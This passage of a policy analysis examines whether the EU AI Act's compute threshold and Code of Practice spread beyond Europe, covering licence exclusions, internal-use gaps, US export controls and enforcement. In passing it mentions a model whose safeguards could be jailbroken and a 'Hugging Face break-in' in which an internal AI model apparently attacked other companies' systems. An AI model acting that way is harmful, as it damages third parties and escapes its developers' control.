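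- **Peru.** A law from July 2023 classifies AI systems by risk and requires transparency and human oversight.
- **Turkey.** A draft law uses a risk classification like the EU's.

ITIF mentions no compute threshold in any of them. Peru could hardly have copied the EU's, because it passed its law before the EU had agreed on a figure. Brazil's Senate could have copied it, because it voted after the AI Act had entered into force.

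Chile's legislators also followed the AI Act to a significant extent, according to *EU AI Act: Will there be Brussels effect(s)?* by the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf. But a country can follow the Act's general structure without adopting its rules for the largest models. The risk categories for uses such as recruitment concern products that companies and public authorities in Chile or Brazil already buy. Legislators outside the United States and China have less reason to think about models above 10^25 FLOP, because few developers in their countries train them.

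ITIF calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". It argues that poorer countries adopt laws they had no part in writing, often to keep access to the European market, and then lack the staff and money to enforce them. It also argues that local firms bear compliance costs that large Western competitors can more easily afford. ITIF therefore recommends flexible rules suited to local needs and more regional cooperation. It also criticizes compute thresholds in richer countries. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls South Korea's threshold a "blunt" obligation.

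Much of ITIF's evidence comes from data protection. Countries that copy EU data protection law can gain free data flows, but the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models offer no such reward. Greenleaf distinguishes imitation by foreign legislatures from the market pressure that Bradford described, and a parliament that copies a law because it finds the text useful is not being coerced. ITIF itself reports that India and South Africa chose not to follow the AI Act.

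The argument about local firms is weak for a compute threshold because a Brazilian start-up that adapts an existing model would almost never reach 10^25 FLOP. The duties would fall mainly on foreign developers. Brazil could also gain a legal right to the safety reports and incident notifications that these companies send to the AI Office. The de facto effect does not provide that right.

ITIF's point about limited resources is stronger. A regulator has to understand those reports before it can act on them, and even the EU has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. A smaller country might get more from sharing that work with its neighbours, as ITIF suggests, than from writing 10^25 into its own law.

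## Where does the effect stop?

The EU can influence a developer only while the developer wants to sell in Europe and expects the EU to enforce its rules. A developer can keep a model out of Europe or use it only inside the company, and another government can stop the developer from selling to Europeans. Each of these has happened, although no developer is publicly known to have withheld a model because of the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

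### Keeping a model out of Europe

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can delay the European launch or block users by location. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, because anyone who has the files can pass them on. The developer has to exclude Europeans in the licence instead.

If the exclusion works, the developer has no EU duties for that model, and customers elsewhere get only the safeguards that the company chooses or their own law requires. Delaying the European release also weakens the effect, but by less. The Code requires a Model Report by the time of the European release, so a company that launches in the United States three months earlier can sell the model there before the AI Office receives the report.

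Meta's Llama models are the best-documented example. In 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model, which could process images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Meta won’t bring future multimodal AI models to EU*. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, the licence for the multimodal models does not cover people domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. This restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain the models.

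Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains how this works for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. A software company in Boston may build a product on one of the multimodal models and sell it in Munich. Developers in its Munich office may even do the work. But a Munich company may not build the same product or help an American affiliate develop or distribute it.

The restriction therefore hurt European developers more than European consumers. It was also a poor way to avoid the AI Act, because a developer that does not want to count as the provider must also rule out other companies' products that use its model in the EU, and Meta expressly allowed them.

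### Was the AI Act the reason?

Data protection is the more likely explanation for Meta's decision. According to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, the company wanted to avoid penalties under EU privacy law after regulators said that training on its users' data might be illegal. However, IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* suggested that the AI Act's transparency and compliance requirements led to the later restriction.

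The compute figures make it unlikely that Meta was avoiding the 10^25 threshold. Meta's model card lists 17 billion active parameters and about 40 trillion training tokens for Llama 4 Scout. The usual formula puts its training compute at about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. Meta restricted this model but made the text-only Llama 3.1 family available in the EU, including the 405B version, which is far above the threshold. A company trying to avoid the systemic-risk duties would have done the opposite. Meta may still have worried about the AI Act's copyright and training data rules, which also apply below the threshold.

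Other companies have also delayed AI products in Europe or not released them there, for various reasons. Apple held back Apple Intelligence features in 2024 because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Meta Is Keeping Its Next Big AI Update Out of the EU*. Meta's AI assistant reached 41 European countries only after a long dispute with privacy authorities, and at first offered only text chat in six languages (McKay, in *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*).

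The causes of more recent cases are less clear. Eight weeks after the duties for general-purpose models began, Tencent (2025) released Hunyuan Image 3.0, one of its models whose licences exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The AI Act alone can't explain an exclusion that covers two countries outside the EU. A year later, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported a three-month delay. Anthropic had been limiting access to its Mythos models because of their hacking abilities, and the US government had imposed export controls in June, so EU law is only one of several possible reasons.

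| Case | What Europe did not get | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | The new features, at first | Competition law |
| Multimodal Llama models, 2024–2025 | Licences for European developers | Mainly data protection; perhaps also the AI Act |
| Meta's AI assistant, 2025 | An early launch and the full set of features | Data protection |
| Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, 2025 | A licence to use the model | Unclear, but not the AI Act alone |
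| Anthropic's most powerful model, 2026 | Access for about three months | Unclear |

Meta itself is the best counterexample to the idea that strict rules drive developers away. In April 2026, it put Muse Spark, a model trained on text, images, video and audio, on the EU market. It also filled in the EU's template for describing training data, published as its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), where it names its Irish subsidiary as the provider and answers "No" when asked whether it has signed the Code.

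The summary is not very informative. The template asks for the most relevant websites the company collected data from, but Meta only refers readers to a general page about its web crawlers. Still, Meta entered the market after rejecting the Code and fulfilled one of the duties, at least formally. In August, Meta also released Muse Glimmer, a smaller multimodal model that anyone can download. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the model's licence as Apache 2.0, which does not exclude Europeans.

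### Models that never reach the market

A developer can also avoid most of the EU duties by not selling a model to anyone. If it does plan to release the model in the EU, some duties begin well before the release:

| Stage | What the AI Act requires | What the Code asks of signatories |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows that training will exceed 10^25 FLOP | Notification within two weeks | A safety framework within four weeks of notification |
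| Development | No general duty to report on research and prototypes | Lighter evaluations at points set in advance, e.g. after a certain amount of training compute |
| Shortly before release | Preparation of the documents and risk assessment | A full assessment of the risks, usually with outside evaluators |
| Release in the EU | All duties for systemic-risk models | A Model Report for the AI Office |
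| Internal use only | Duties only if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU | No separate duty if the law does not cover the model |

How much remains uncovered depends largely on what "essential" means. Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, keeps it for its own engineers and uses it to write much of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe. If the Commission considers that work essential to the chatbot, the internal model is covered. If it considers the model replaceable by human programmers, the company has no duties for it, even though its training compute was 30 times the threshold. There is no public decision on such a case.

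The gap is becoming more important as companies use AI to develop AI, because they can gain a lot from a model without ever offering it to customers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an essay by Kristo Lehtonen of the Finnish fund Sitra, who pointed to Anthropic's report that its models were doing a growing share of its development work.

An internal model can also harm people outside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The Act's exemption for testing before release makes sense for ordinary research, because a regulator can't review every experiment. It is much harder to defend when the model being tested can attack other companies' computers.

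California's required summaries of the risks from internal use cover some of this gap. A company that wanted to follow the strictest rule everywhere would have to follow California's on this point, although that rule does not cover an internal model just above the EU threshold.

The EU could also place safety teams inside the leading AI laboratories. Hungary has proposed this, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). These teams could notice a dangerous internal model long before its release. But a company in California would probably agree only if it valued the European market enough, and the EU would need a clear legal basis for inspecting models that are not on that market.

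### How does Washington push back?

The US government objects to EU digital rules in general and has used trade policy against them. In August 2025, President Trump threatened on social media to impose new tariffs and restrict exports of American chips if countries did not remove digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. His threat and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's later demands over steel tariffs were much broader than the AI Act, and neither singled out the 10^25 FLOP threshold or the Code.

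A trade threat puts pressure on the Commission more than on the developers. OpenAI still has to comply with the AI Act while the EU and the US argue about steel, but when the Commission considers fining OpenAI, it also has to think about European steelmakers. The threat can therefore work without any change in the law if it makes officials more cautious about using their powers. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because a case the Commission decides not to open usually leaves no public trace.

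The Trump administration also opposes common international rules. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan aimed to deregulate AI, although Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84* noted that this would not protect American companies from regulation abroad. At talks with Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). A week earlier, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) described Washington's attempt to strengthen its own AI alliance.

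American companies do not necessarily behave as their government would like. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis in which American companies were the largest group outside the EU to mention the AI Act in their disclosures. But many of them may mention it simply because they sell AI products in Europe, and the article acknowledges that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital rules by redesigning only their European services.

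### The June 2026 export-control order

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Yao and Guo write in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) that the order also applied to foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Because separating users by jurisdiction was so difficult, the company disabled both models for all customers, including Americans.

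According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the problem was narrow and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. European customers lost access to the models because of this dispute, in which neither they nor the AI Office had a say. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

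The American order became a worldwide shutdown because the company could not apply it to one group of customers without affecting the rest. Some EU rules become worldwide standards for the same reason. The order depended on customers' nationality, but an internet address shows only their location. EU duties depend on where a company offers its model, so they are easier to limit to one region.

The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it can't make an American company supply one. The US government can stop the supply even if the model meets the EU's conditions.

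Washington's order controlled whether Europeans could use the models but did not change Anthropic's duties in Europe, which still applied when access returned. The episode therefore does not mean that Washington can simply replace the EU's rules. The shutdown also seriously harmed Anthropic's business, according to the two Fudan researchers, who are generally critical of the company's motives. American developers therefore have a strong reason to lobby against similar orders, and the government has a reason to issue them rarely.

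### Is Europe willing to enforce its own rules?

A developer that expects the EU to weaken its rules or rarely enforce them can prepare separate documents for Europe and change nothing else in its business. Doubts about enforcement can limit the effect even if the law doesn't change.

Some of the criticism comes from the Commission's political allies. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission worked too slowly for AI. The New York Times, whose reporters interviewed more than 20 people, went further and called the AI Act a cautionary tale. According to Uuk, the newspaper blamed worries about competitiveness, the delay to the high-risk rules and the shortage of staff and money. It also found that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate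 more strictly, because doing so might harm Europe if other countries did not follow.

Henna Virkkunen promised this autumn that the Commission would keep enforcing the rules, and argued that regulation can support innovation by creating trust. In September, the EU demanded that AI companies prove that they comply with safety rules if they want to operate in the region, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. The requests for information since August show that the Commission is also taking action.

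The criticism about delays fits the rules for high-risk systems better than those for general-purpose models, which began on schedule. But the Commission has yet to show what happens when a large developer gives an unsatisfactory answer. Members of the European Parliament disagree about how much power the EU has here, and Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptics note that most leading developers are based elsewhere. That is no obstacle in Bradford's theory, in which the customers' location matters more than the company's, but it hinders inspectors because the chips, the training records and most of the engineers are abroad.

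### Checking what developers say about compute

Uuk reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, the civil-society groups behind November's open letter to European leaders, wanted the EU to be able to check developers' evaluation results as well as their compute figures.

The public can do very little of this. For Muse Spark, Meta selected the template's highest range, "more than 10 trillion" tokens, for text, for images and video, and for audio. If Meta trained the model on at least 30 trillion tokens in total, the model would exceed 10^25 FLOP if it had about 56 billion or more active parameters. The summary doesn't give the parameter count, so readers can't tell whether the model exceeds the threshold.

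The AI Office can demand the missing figures and compare two estimates, one based on the model and its data and the other on the hardware. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but its records show that the project used 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for four weeks. At 50% utilisation, the chips could have performed about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is about 50% more than the developer declared, well above the 30% error that the Commission accepts, so the Office would have good reason to ask questions.

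The developer might have a good answer, such as that a third of the time went into failed experiments, which do not count. To check that answer, the Office would need detailed logs and people who can interpret them. It would also have to trust that the logs are complete, since they come from the developer. Independent records from a cloud provider or a data centre would help, but a developer that owns its chips may not have any.

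Better figures on compute would settle only some questions. Martino Lena argues that companies also make important choices about what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without prescribing them. This would be easier to introduce than technical inspections, but it would still depend on companies describing their decisions honestly.

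### Why does the EU still want a global agreement?

The EU has spent the autumn of 2026 seeking an international agreement, which it would need less if it expected the market to spread its rules worldwide. In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the Commission, signed a statement calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release. They also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents and to consider a new international body to set standards and verify compliance.

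The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States and China develop most of the largest models, and France is one of the EU's largest members. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the UK's G20 presidency.

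The EU has kept seeking a global agreement on AI safety despite Trump's opposition. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Brussels hoped that a weaker president would make an agreement more likely, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Virkkunen said that the EU was pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. On 1 December, the Belarusian news site Charter97 relayed a Politico report that EU ministers had again proposed a global agreement after new warnings from Anthropic's chief executive (*В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ*, 2026).

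These efforts suggest that the EU does not trust the market alone to spread its standards. The Financial Times reported that Brussels was warning that fierce competition was leading to the release of powerful models without sufficient safety testing. Brussels would have less reason to give this warning if the AI Act and the Code had already made good testing normal everywhere. The Commission is also reportedly reluctant to regulate more strictly unless others do the same, which suggests that it is not confident in the Brussels effect.

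But a government can believe in the Brussels effect and still want a treaty, because a treaty can do things that the market can't. It could cover a model that a company uses only internally or sells only in China. It could also give Brazil or India the right to see incident reports that now go to the AI Office. Virkkunen argued that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and are likely to happen again. Even perfect compliance by every company selling in Europe would not solve that problem.

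The September statement also doesn't say whether an agreement would include the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. As Stanciuc describes it, the new body would call governments together when AI capabilities, rather than training compute, cross agreed thresholds. The EU could therefore get the international testing rules it wants without persuading anyone else to adopt its compute threshold.
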